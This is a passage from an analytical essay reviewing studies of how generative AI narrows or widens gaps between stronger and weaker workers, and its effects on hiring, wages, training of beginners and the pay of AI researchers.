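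A narrower gap in finished work doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more alike in ability. After the Argentine participants sent their replies, Cruces and colleagues took the AI assistant away and asked everyone to identify the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. Less-educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among more-educated people, the difference was 0.071, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

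The gap between the two education groups on these questions was 0.300 among people who had never had the assistant and 0.200 among those who had. The difference could be due to chance, so AI may have left the underlying gap unchanged. A less-educated worker who wrote a good reply with AI might therefore still be at a disadvantage if her boss asked her to explain it.

How people used the assistant seems to have affected how well they answered the later questions. Those who asked it for help with most of the task wrote equally good replies however long they spent, but the ones who spent longer did about two-thirds of a standard deviation better on those questions. The economists didn't assign how long people spent, so more conscientious people may have both spent longer and remembered more. Still, someone who pastes in an answer without reading it carefully would probably struggle to explain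 it, and 64% of the replies from people who used the assistant included a full copy of its text.

The customer support agents kept more of their gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how agents performed during outages, when the software offered no suggestions. They still solved problems faster than they had before the company introduced the tool. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. Handling similar chats every day for months gave them far more chance to learn than the Argentines had in one 20-minute exercise. The Argentines also answered questions about a problem they had just worked on, so their results provide little evidence about whether AI helps people learn skills they could use on a new one.

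### Tasks on which the gap widened

In Kenya, weaker business owners did worse after gaining access to AI, according to *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Nicholas Otis and colleagues. They gave a random half of 640 small business owners an assistant based on GPT-4, which the owners could consult over WhatsApp, and gave the other half standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, and those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

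In an invented example, one shop makes a profit of $80 a week and another makes $120. With AI, the first shop's profit falls by 10% to $72 and the second's rises by 15% to $138, so the gap grows from $40 to $66. In the formula, k is then 1.65 and m is minus $60. When m is negative, AI can leave someone with low unassisted performance worse off, as it did the weaker Kenyan owners.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* explains that strong and weak business owners asked an AI assistant similar questions and received similar advice, but used it differently. The assistant gave several suggestions at a time, and weaker owners were more likely to pick general ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can cost money without solving the problem. Stronger owners adapted the advice to their businesses. One worked out how to keep the power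 on during blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to a cybercafé.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the owners' behavior and did not test it separately. The owners without AI had the business guides, so the study compared AI with the guides rather than with no help. If those guides helped weaker owners most, they caused part of the widening. The gain among stronger owners is also less certain than the finding for weaker owners.

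ChatGPT also helped stronger students more in a debating contest. For *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024), Roldán-Monés organised debates among 142 students at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023, on questions such as whether the state should set rents. After a first round without AI, a random half of the students had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare for the remaining debates. Judges scored the recordings without knowing about the experiment.

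Among students who scored in the top half of the first round, those with ChatGPT scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those without it. In the bottom half, ChatGPT made no difference to total scores. It helped weaker students present their arguments more clearly, but not choose better evidence or answer an opponent. The average gain across all students was too small to distinguish from zero, and splitting 142 students into four groups leaves only about 35 in each, so the result needs repeating.

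Roldán-Monés suggests that AI narrows gaps when people can copy its answer and widens them when they can't. A debater has to understand an argument well enough to defend it aloud against new objections. This explanation fits the Argentine emails and the debates, but it fits the Kenyan case less exactly, because the owners could copy the advice and copying it was sometimes a mistake. Whether people can copy an answer also depends on the technology available. The customer support tool suggested replies during live conversations, and a similar tool for speech might have helped weaker debaters more.

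Studies of programmers point in both directions. According to Cruces and colleagues, three field experiments with 4,867 developers found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced people. But in *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that in the United States in 2024, AI wrote 41% of Python functions for the newest users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and 28% for the most experienced. Programmers who moved to the average American rate of about 30% submitted 2.4% more changes.

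In that first version, Daniotti and colleagues expected heavier use by beginners to narrow the gap between beginners and experts, other things being equal. The version they published in 2026, which covered more than 160,000 developers, found that the gains went mainly to experienced programmers, even though beginners used AI more. It found little evidence of any benefit early in a career.

The experiments are better evidence about the effect of access, because they assigned the assistant at random, whereas programmers on GitHub chose when to use it. The GitHub data show more about how people work outside experiments. But the number of changes submitted is a poor measure of quality, and it may rise for experienced programmers because they know which tasks to give the AI. Daniotti and colleagues identified AI-written code from its style, so their results cover a mixture of tools available up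 to the end of 2024, including GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of such studies, finds a similar division between simple and complex tasks. It calls a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four counts: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other and how much the worker must know about the situation. On simple tasks, beginners tend to gain more from AI. On complex tasks, some studies find that less skilled workers gain more, and others find that more skilled workers do. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so counting results may overstate how often AI narrows the gap in professional work.

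### Why better AI could reverse the result

The effect on the gap may also change as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) shows how a gap can narrow and then widen even though the workers and their jobs stay the same. In its model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker hands a task to AI only if AI is better at it than she is. In the simplest version, her output is the square root of the product of her skills at the two tasks. Because the skills multiply, doing one task well is worth more to a worker who also does the other well.

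Suppose a lawyer researches cases and advises clients, and her output is the square root of the product of her skills at the two tasks. A weaker lawyer with a skill of 4 at both has an output of 4, and a stronger lawyer with a skill of 9 at both has an output of 9. AI can do the research but can't advise clients.

| AI's skill at research | Weaker lawyer's output | Stronger lawyer's output | Gap | k |
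|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 4 | 9 | 5 | |
| **9** | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| **25** | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.0 |
| **49** | 14 | 21 | 7 | 1.4 |

When AI's research skill reaches 9, only the weaker lawyer benefits, because the stronger one is already that good. The weaker lawyer's output rises to √(9 × 4), or 6, and the gap narrows. Beyond that point, AI complements ability instead of substituting for it. Both lawyers use AI for research and differ only in how well they advise clients, so each further improvement in AI's research adds more to the output of the one who advises better.

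The gap in the table widens only in absolute terms. Without AI, the stronger lawyer produces 2.25 times as much as the weaker one, and in every row with AI she produces 1.5 times as much. If clients paid in proportion to output, AI would also reduce the ratio between the lawyers' incomes, even in the last row. The output ratio can rise again if the two tasks depend on each other more strongly than in this formula, for instance when excellent research is nearly useless without good advice.

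The result also depends on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Suppose Ada has a skill of 16 at research and 4 at advice, and Ben has 4 at research and 9 at advice. Ada's output is 8 and Ben's is 6. An AI with a skill of 9 at research raises Ben's output to 9, so he overtakes Ada. An AI with a skill of 9 at advice instead raises Ada's output to 12 and does nothing for Ben, which widens the gap between them from 2 to 6.

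Across the population, people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal SAT scores among 1,618 working people. The pattern may be different inside a firm that hires people of similar overall ability. It will employ some people who are excellent at research but bad at advising, and others who are the reverse, because somebody bad at both wouldn't get in and somebody excellent at both would work for a better firm. An experiment at one company therefore may not predict how AI changes the gaps between workers across a country.

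This model fits the results so far fairly well. Seven of the ten experiments and natural experiments that Benzell and Myers list found that the gap narrowed. In their view, many of the AI tools tested were better than the weakest workers but not better than the best, which narrows gaps when abilities are correlated. But they already knew these results when they built the model, so the fit only weakly supports its prediction that gaps will widen later. A better test would give the same workers a series of increasingly strong AI models.

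Riedl and Weidmann came closest to this by using two models of very different quality. They found no sign that the better model, GPT-4o, changed which people gained most, which is slight evidence against the idea that the pattern shifts as AI improves. But GPT-4o, which got 71% of answers right, was better than the average person and probably worse than the best people, so it may not have reached the point where gaps begin to widen.

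Benzell and Myers also assume that workers know when AI is better than they are. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand case didn't know, and the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have misjudged which advice to follow. Such mistakes mean AI can lower some workers' output, which can't happen in the model.

Loury expects gaps to widen first and narrow later, while Benzell and Myers's model suggests they narrow first and widen later when workers who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Loury is considering incomes across society and how quickly families adapt, whereas Benzell and Myers are considering output in one job. On single tasks, the early evidence fits Benzell and Myers better.

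### Stronger models and agents

Most of these studies tested models much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. The debaters had GPT-3.5, the consultants and Kenyan owners had GPT-4, and the newest model among the experiments that named one was GPT-4.1. The studies' exact figures for m and k are therefore out of date. On written tasks that people can finish by copying the model's answer, a better model should raise m and probably lower k further, because even a strong worker would add less to that answer.

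Results that came from the AI's mistakes are the most likely to change as models improve. A model that used the clue in the interview notes would have helped the consultants with the brand case instead of misleading them. The Kenyan result may last longer, because an assistant that answers questions over WhatsApp has only the information about a shop that its owner provides. But a system with access to the shop's accounts could give more specific advice, and weaker owners might then gain more.

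None of these studies gave workers an agent, an AI system that carries out a long series of steps by itself, such as writing, running and correcting a program. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, before most programmers used agents. If an agent does a whole job and the worker passes on the result unchanged, the worker's ability makes no difference and k is zero. In Benzell and Myers's model, gaps also disappear once AI does every task better than anyone.

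Few jobs are like that throughout. Somebody still has to decide which work is worth doing, explain what the client wants and notice when a result is wrong. If one lawyer can supervise twenty agents, a small advantage in judgement affects twenty contracts instead of one, much as recording multiplies a small advantage in singing in Rosen's theory. Agents could therefore narrow the gap between two lawyers on each contract but widen the gap in how much good work they do in a year. Experiments that measure only a single task would miss the wider yearly gap.

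Single-task experiments also give beginners and experienced workers the same work, though employers rarely do. The economist Guy Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that junior staff tend to do the more routine written tasks, which AI can most easily take over. With AI's help, a junior lawyer might draft a contract almost as well as a senior one, but her firm might no longer need her to draft it.

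## What happens to hiring and wages when the gap on a task shrinks

A junior lawyer who uses AI to draft as well as a senior one won't necessarily earn as much. Benzell and Myers point out that in most experiments with AI tools, nobody changes jobs and no employer reorganises the work. Outside an experiment, more people can offer the same work, so its price may fall. Firms may need fewer people to do it, and they may stop hiring the beginners who used to learn on the easy parts.

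### Prices and the number of jobs

Suppose 100 lawyers in a city each draft 100 contracts a year for $2,000 apiece, so each earns $200,000. An AI tool then lets each of them draft 200. If clients want the same 10,000 contracts, 50 lawyers can do the work. If the fee halves and clients buy 20,000 contracts, all 100 lawyers keep their jobs and still earn $200,000. If clients buy 30,000 at that fee, there is work for 150 lawyers. The number of jobs therefore depends on how much more people buy when the price drops. On online freelance markets, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

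Now suppose the tool also lets paralegals, who assist lawyers but are not qualified as lawyers, draft equally good contracts. If the law allows it and plenty of paralegals will work for $60,000 a year, competition brings the fee down to $300 a contract, because each paralegal can draft 200 a year. Lawyers have to match that fee, so they also earn $60,000 from drafting, although they draft twice as much as before. The rent to ability that lawyers used to earn now goes to clients through lower fees. A senior lawyer whom clients trust for advice can still charge for it, so she may earn far more than a paralegal even if she drafts no better.

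### Which part of the job a machine takes over

Pay depends on how useful a job is and on how many people can do it. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compares American crossing guards, who earn about $36,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $137,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost anyone could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while controllers need long training. If AI let anyone direct aircraft safely, controllers' pay would probably fall much closer to the guards'.

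The economist David Autor and his colleague Neil Thompson built a model on this idea in *Expertise* (2025). They assume that people who can do a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. They also treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and assume that whoever holds the job must do every task that machines haven't taken over.

If a machine takes over the difficult tasks, less expert people can enter the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones. Their pay rises, but fewer people qualify, so employment falls. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic record-keeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks such as checking prices against official minimums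 and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeepers and accounting clerks** | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| **Stock and inventory clerks** | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, the accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while nearly a third of their jobs disappeared. The inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers almost tripled.

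A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the model on 303. They compared official American lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They measured how expert a task was by the words in its description, on the theory that experts use rare words that belong to one field. Relative pay fell and employment grew in occupations that lost expert tasks, while the reverse happened in occupations that lost simple tasks.

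These results are good evidence that automation can push pay and jobs in opposite directions, but they cover a period before generative AI. The reason for the fall in accounting jobs is uncertain. Autor and Thompson attribute it to a shortage of qualified people, but acknowledge that businesses may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The growth of warehouses probably also created many inventory jobs.

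What happened to inventory clerks is a mixed result for anyone who wants to make talent less scarce. Their job became open to more people, as egalitarians would like, but it also became worse. The change helped people who moved into it from work paying $10 an hour and hurt those who already had it.

Autor hopes AI can do better than that. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people without elite degrees do some of the work now done by doctors, lawyers and programmers. His example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe medicines, which only doctors could once do. With AI's help, many more workers might make decisions of that kind, though Autor did not forecast that they would.

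In Autor's own model, such a change would lower doctors' pay by making them less scarce. Nurses would gain if the new work still required knowledge that most people lack. If the work were only reading AI's instructions aloud, the job would resemble the inventory clerk's. Autor's hope depends on AI adding to the expertise of people in the middle without making that expertise unnecessary. It also depends on licensing rules, since nurse practitioners could take over doctors' tasks only where the law allowed it.

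### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Erik Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer-support study.

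After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, the exposed jobs had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had at the same growth rate as the rest, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms in the payroll data grew by about 6%, so the data show no sign of mass job losses.

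Firms employed fewer young people in exposed jobs because they hired fewer, even though departures from those jobs also became rarer. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. In occupations where people mostly work through tasks with AI, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. The economists sorted occupations into these two types using records of conversations with Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

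Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found little difference in how base pay changed between more and less exposed jobs. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Either the two effects in Autor and Thompson's model cancelled out, or employers were slow to change salaries. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The pay of people in a job also doesn't show what happened to those who were never hired for it, so young people could have suffered large losses even while salaries held steady.

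*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees fell by 5 percentage points at the start of their careers. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. That earnings loss is larger than the roughly 9% that Canadians initially lost by graduating into a typical recession. The Canadians caught up by moving to better firms, but today's graduates may not be able to if those firms keep hiring fewer beginners.

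None of this proves that AI caused the change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their estimates hold up when they leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. It is hard to know which figure is better. The smaller one is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt educated young workers, but if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

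Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, and the economists estimate that 13 of the 30 points lost since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their earlier position. A more serious problem is that a large government survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the payroll sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the economy as a whole. Young people in exposed office jobs at these firms have fared badly, but the national effect could be considerably smaller than 19%.

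*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study of white-collar work by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group that studies job advertisements. They found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers weren't laid off and are instead "not being hired in the first place".

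The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Their data on job advertisements are more direct evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed.

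### Pay in Denmark and Beijing

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but they earned and worked about as much as other workers. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects on earnings and hours at less than 1%.

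The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. A 3% saving of time is too small to change pay much, and the Danish surveys ended before most workers used AI agents. Comparing users with non-users also reveals little about people no firm hired. Still, the Danish study has better data on who used AI than the American one, which uses occupation as a proxy. The Danish study is a good reason to doubt that AI had already changed many salaries by 2024.

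Evidence from China points to a large fall in pay for educated workers. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to compare advertised pay in 1,383 neighbourhoods before and after ChatGPT. It measures each neighbourhood's exposure to generative AI from the jobs advertised there in 2018. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, advertised pay fell by about 13% relative to other neighbourhoods, or 14% after adjusting for the government's crackdown on technology firms, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump.

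Exposure to AI was associated with higher pay in jobs that asked for little education and lower pay in jobs that asked for a master's degree or more. If AI caused this pattern, it narrowed the wage gap between skill levels, mainly by lowering pay at the top. But when the researchers tested whether the effect of ChatGPT's release differed by education, the difference they found could have been due to chance.

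The fall was also suspiciously large and fast. The estimated fall for 2023 alone is 17.5%, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and its Chinese rivals opened to the public only during that year. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, when the crackdown on technology firms began. By 2024 the estimated loss had shrunk to about 10% and could have been due to chance. Advertisements also show what firms offer new recruits, so a shift towards lower-paid jobs would look like a pay cut. AI may have contributed to the fall, but it probably did not cause all of it.

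### How beginners learn when the easy work disappears

Junior staff usually pay for part of their training by doing routine work. Suppose a law firm pays a new lawyer $120,000 a year and bills clients $100,000 a year for her drafting. It loses $20,000 a year for the three years she spends learning. After that she brings in $30,000 a year more than she costs, so the firm recovers its $60,000 in two years. If AI drafts contracts for almost nothing and clients will pay only $30,000 a year for her work, the firm loses $90,000 a year, or $270,000 in total. It would then need nine years to recover its loss, and a rival could hire her away before that.

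Each firm would therefore rather hire experienced lawyers than train new ones, even if all firms would be better off with a steady supply of trained lawyers. The new lawyer could offer to work for $30,000 while she learns, but that is much easier if her parents are rich. Low-paid training would make family background matter more in law, even though AI had made legal ability less scarce.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice and from mentors. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, youth employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers could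 equally reflect education, because it isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates. The result for experienced workers still holds after that adjustment.

Employers also seem to expect more of the beginners they still hire. Data from the consulting firm PwC, reported by Fortune (2026), show that entry-level jobs now require skills that employers used to expect of senior staff. Dan Priest, PwC's chief AI officer in the United States, said that employers can't "simply" raise the bar and "hope talent appears". Someone has to give beginners the practice they used to get in junior jobs.

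AI might provide some of it. The customer-support agents who had followed an AI tool's suggestions for months still worked faster when the tool was down, so they had learned something from it. AI may also make it easier to change occupation in mid-career. The Burning Glass Institute argues in its November report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, that AI is opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them". Those routes help people who already have a career more than people trying to start one.

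### Losing out by ability instead of by occupation

Workers who lose their jobs to a machine have usually been able to learn another trade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects this to be much harder with AI. His January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He acknowledged that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

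Some 250 years ago, Amodei notes, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines made farmers more productive, then took over nearly all the work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. He thinks they could move because each machine replaced only a narrow range of human abilities. If a technology replaced only junior lawyers, they could still go into finance or consulting, which need similar general abilities but different knowledge. AI threatens jobs in all three fields at once, and Amodei expects it to be good at whatever new jobs appear too.

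Amodei adds that AI seems to match people of lower ability first and then those of higher ability. In programming, he writes, Anthropic's models went from the level of a mediocre programmer to a strong one and then a very strong one, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. People of lower ability would then lose out in every field, and he fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

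Suppose three programmers have abilities of 40, 60 and 80, and an AI system programs at 50. In an experiment, the weakest programmer uses it and rises to 50, so the gap between her and the best shrinks from 40 points to 30. But an employer who can buy the AI's work for a few dollars has no reason to pay her a salary for work of the same quality. The experiments that found the largest gains among weaker workers may therefore be early signs of which workers firms can do without.

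Retraining gives her new knowledge but does little to raise her general ability. If she spends two years learning accountancy, where she could reach 40 but AI is already at 50, she has the same problem in a new field, and AI may have reached 70 by the time she finishes. The best programmer could retrain successfully but has less need to.

The example assumes that people have one level of ability for everything, but the abilities employers pay for are only partly correlated. A poor programmer may be very good at calming frightened patients. Amodei doubts that a human touch will protect many jobs, since some people already find AI more patient than a therapist. Many people with low test scores do physical work, which language models can't do. He answers that machines already do much of that work and predicts that AI will speed up the development of robots, but so far cleaners' jobs have been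 safer than junior programmers' jobs.

The evidence on hiring and pay doesn't yet show the pattern Amodei fears. The American gap is between younger and older workers, who don't necessarily differ in general ability, and the Beijing study suggests pay fell most where employers wanted the most education. Both findings are compatible with his claim about people competing within one occupation, but neither tests it. His position also means he benefits if people believe his products are powerful, though a company has little to gain from announcing that they may create an underclass.

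*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more hopeful outcome. It finds that new kinds of work have created new kinds of expertise that employers pay extra for, which has helped to offset the jobs lost to automation. Amodei replies that AI companies find out what their models can't do and train the next ones to do it, often within months. If he is right, the tasks left to people in Autor and Thompson's model will keep disappearing before many people can become expert in them.

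The Nordic conscription records could help test this, because researchers can match the men's ability scores to their later earnings. If men with low scores who leave exposed occupations earn about as much in their next field as similar men did before 2022, retraining still works. If they earn less than those earlier men in whichever office job they move to, while men with high scores recover, that would support Amodei.

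## Who gains when ability becomes cheap

When paralegals with an AI tool draft a city's 10,000 contracts for $300 each instead of the lawyers' $2,000, clients save $17 million a year. They keep all of it because many paralegals can use the tool and compete on price.

If only a few paralegals could use the tool well, they could charge more than $300 and keep part of the money. If one company sold the only good tool, it could charge nearly $1,700 per contract, and clients would save almost nothing. Lawyers working without the tool could limit that price only by cutting their own fees. So when ability stops being scarce, the rent it earned goes to whoever has something else that is still scarce, or to customers if nobody does.

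### People who use AI well

Skill at using AI may be scarce. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. On the exam afterward, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%.

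Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades. Students who were good at asking it precise questions and checking its answers gained much more than those who weren't, and beginners gained a lot only if they had this skill. Anand and Idan conclude that AI narrowed inequality between students with different grades but created a new inequality between people who use AI well and those who don't.

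The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. If ChatGPT adds eight points to every student's score, the gap between strong and weak students stays the same. The paper's exploratory analysis suggests that conventional studying may narrow gaps more. Among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most, while the gains with ChatGPT were more even.

The second half has better support but is still uncertain. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, which may have distorted the comparison. The exam was about language models, so students who were already good at using them probably also knew more about the subject. The paper describes its measure of that skill inconsistently, once as the students' own rating and once as inferred from their behaviour. Still, Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who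 do best alone do not always do best with AI.

Skill at using AI may not earn people much extra pay for long. Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners a list of the main topics and a suggested order for studying them. Their average score was 45%, against 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and the standard deviation of their scores fell from 22 points to 14. The higher average could be due to chance, but the list seemed to give the most help to the students who were worst at using AI. If a short guide can replace much of the skill, employers have little reason to pay extra for it. The skill would keep its value if AI tools changed so quickly that guides were always out of date.

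### People with good judgement

Many people expect judgement, the ability to tell what is worth doing and whether the result is any good, to stay scarce. According to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026), some AI optimists and some critics agree that machines can't be taught taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this claim on AI research. It defines research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and covers the last two. The test sets eight research problems, such as choosing the data to train a model on. A human expert or an AI model decides which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer carries them out in both cases, so coding skill makes little difference. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

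Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and compared each model with the best expert on each problem. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

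These results are strong evidence that machines can make good research decisions. But the test gave researchers a clear problem and a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The best experts were also more careful about luck than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. They checked how much a result varied between runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

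Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Inventing a method may take longer than 40 hours of computing allows, so the test can't show whether the AI models or the experts would be better at it.

Anthropic used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test judgement about which projects are worth doing. It estimates that human researchers pick the better proposal 77% of the time, while its best model did so 60%. Other researchers decided which proposal was better, and before discussing their scores, they agreed with outside colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above chance. If experts struggle to recognise a good choice, employers will too, and they may pay for reputation instead. Mijs argued that talent earns money only when somebody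 in authority recognises it, and judgement seems a good example.

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) expects a different kind of skill to stay scarce: skill gained from first-hand experience, because the data used to train AI don't contain such experience. In his model, wages for this skill rise as AI gets cheaper, because people who save money on what machines do can spend more on what machines can't do. An experienced midwife would benefit, and so might a lawyer who has sat through hundreds of negotiations. But this is a prediction from theory, and employers may find ways to record experience, as the software company did when its customer-support tool learned from its best agents.

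### AI researchers on very high pay

Some of the people who build AI are now very highly paid, much as Rosen's theory of superstars would predict. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes pay at China's large AI companies. The dollar figures use a rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Yearly pay package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Top researchers** | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | A few at each company |
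| **Well-known specialists** | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| **Most sought-after new graduates** | 5 million yuan ($700,000) or more | Dozens at each company |
| **Ordinary researchers** | 2 to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) | The largest group |

In China, doctoral students on internships can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 a month two years earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages at 20 million yuan. In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports offers of up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options. American figures are higher but disputed. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered researchers up to $100 million to join, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size.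 Most of these numbers come from recruiters, rivals and unnamed employees, so they are rough guides.

The size of AI budgets helps explain the pay. Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, told an interviewer that 100 million yuan a year is "not expensive" for the very best researchers, because training models costs tens of billions (凤凰网, *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”*, 2026). If a company spends 20 billion yuan on training and one researcher makes that spending 1% more effective, she saves it 200 million yuan, or twice her pay. Chief executives' pay works the same way in Gabaix and Landier's model, where a small advantage is worth more to a bigger firm.

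The scarcity comes partly from limited access to machines. One Chinese recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that only about 200 people in the country could lead the training of a large model. They learned by doing it on thousands of chips, which few companies own, so many equally able people have never had the chance. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on a Chinese business site, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues that the very high pay goes to people in whatever position is the tightest bottleneck, and that the same person is paid less when the bottleneck moves.

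Several things could bring this pay down. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some reveal it in interviews. Fewer companies may also bid for them. ChinaTechNews reports that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending on training new models, and Wei expects seven or eight to remain in 2027. He thinks the market turned in 2026, when some graduates with papers at leading conferences couldn't get an interview. 华尔街见闻 reports pay rising at every level, so companies may be paying more to fewer people. AI could also do part of the work, as TasteVal suggests. A fall in investment could also lower pay, since the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026.

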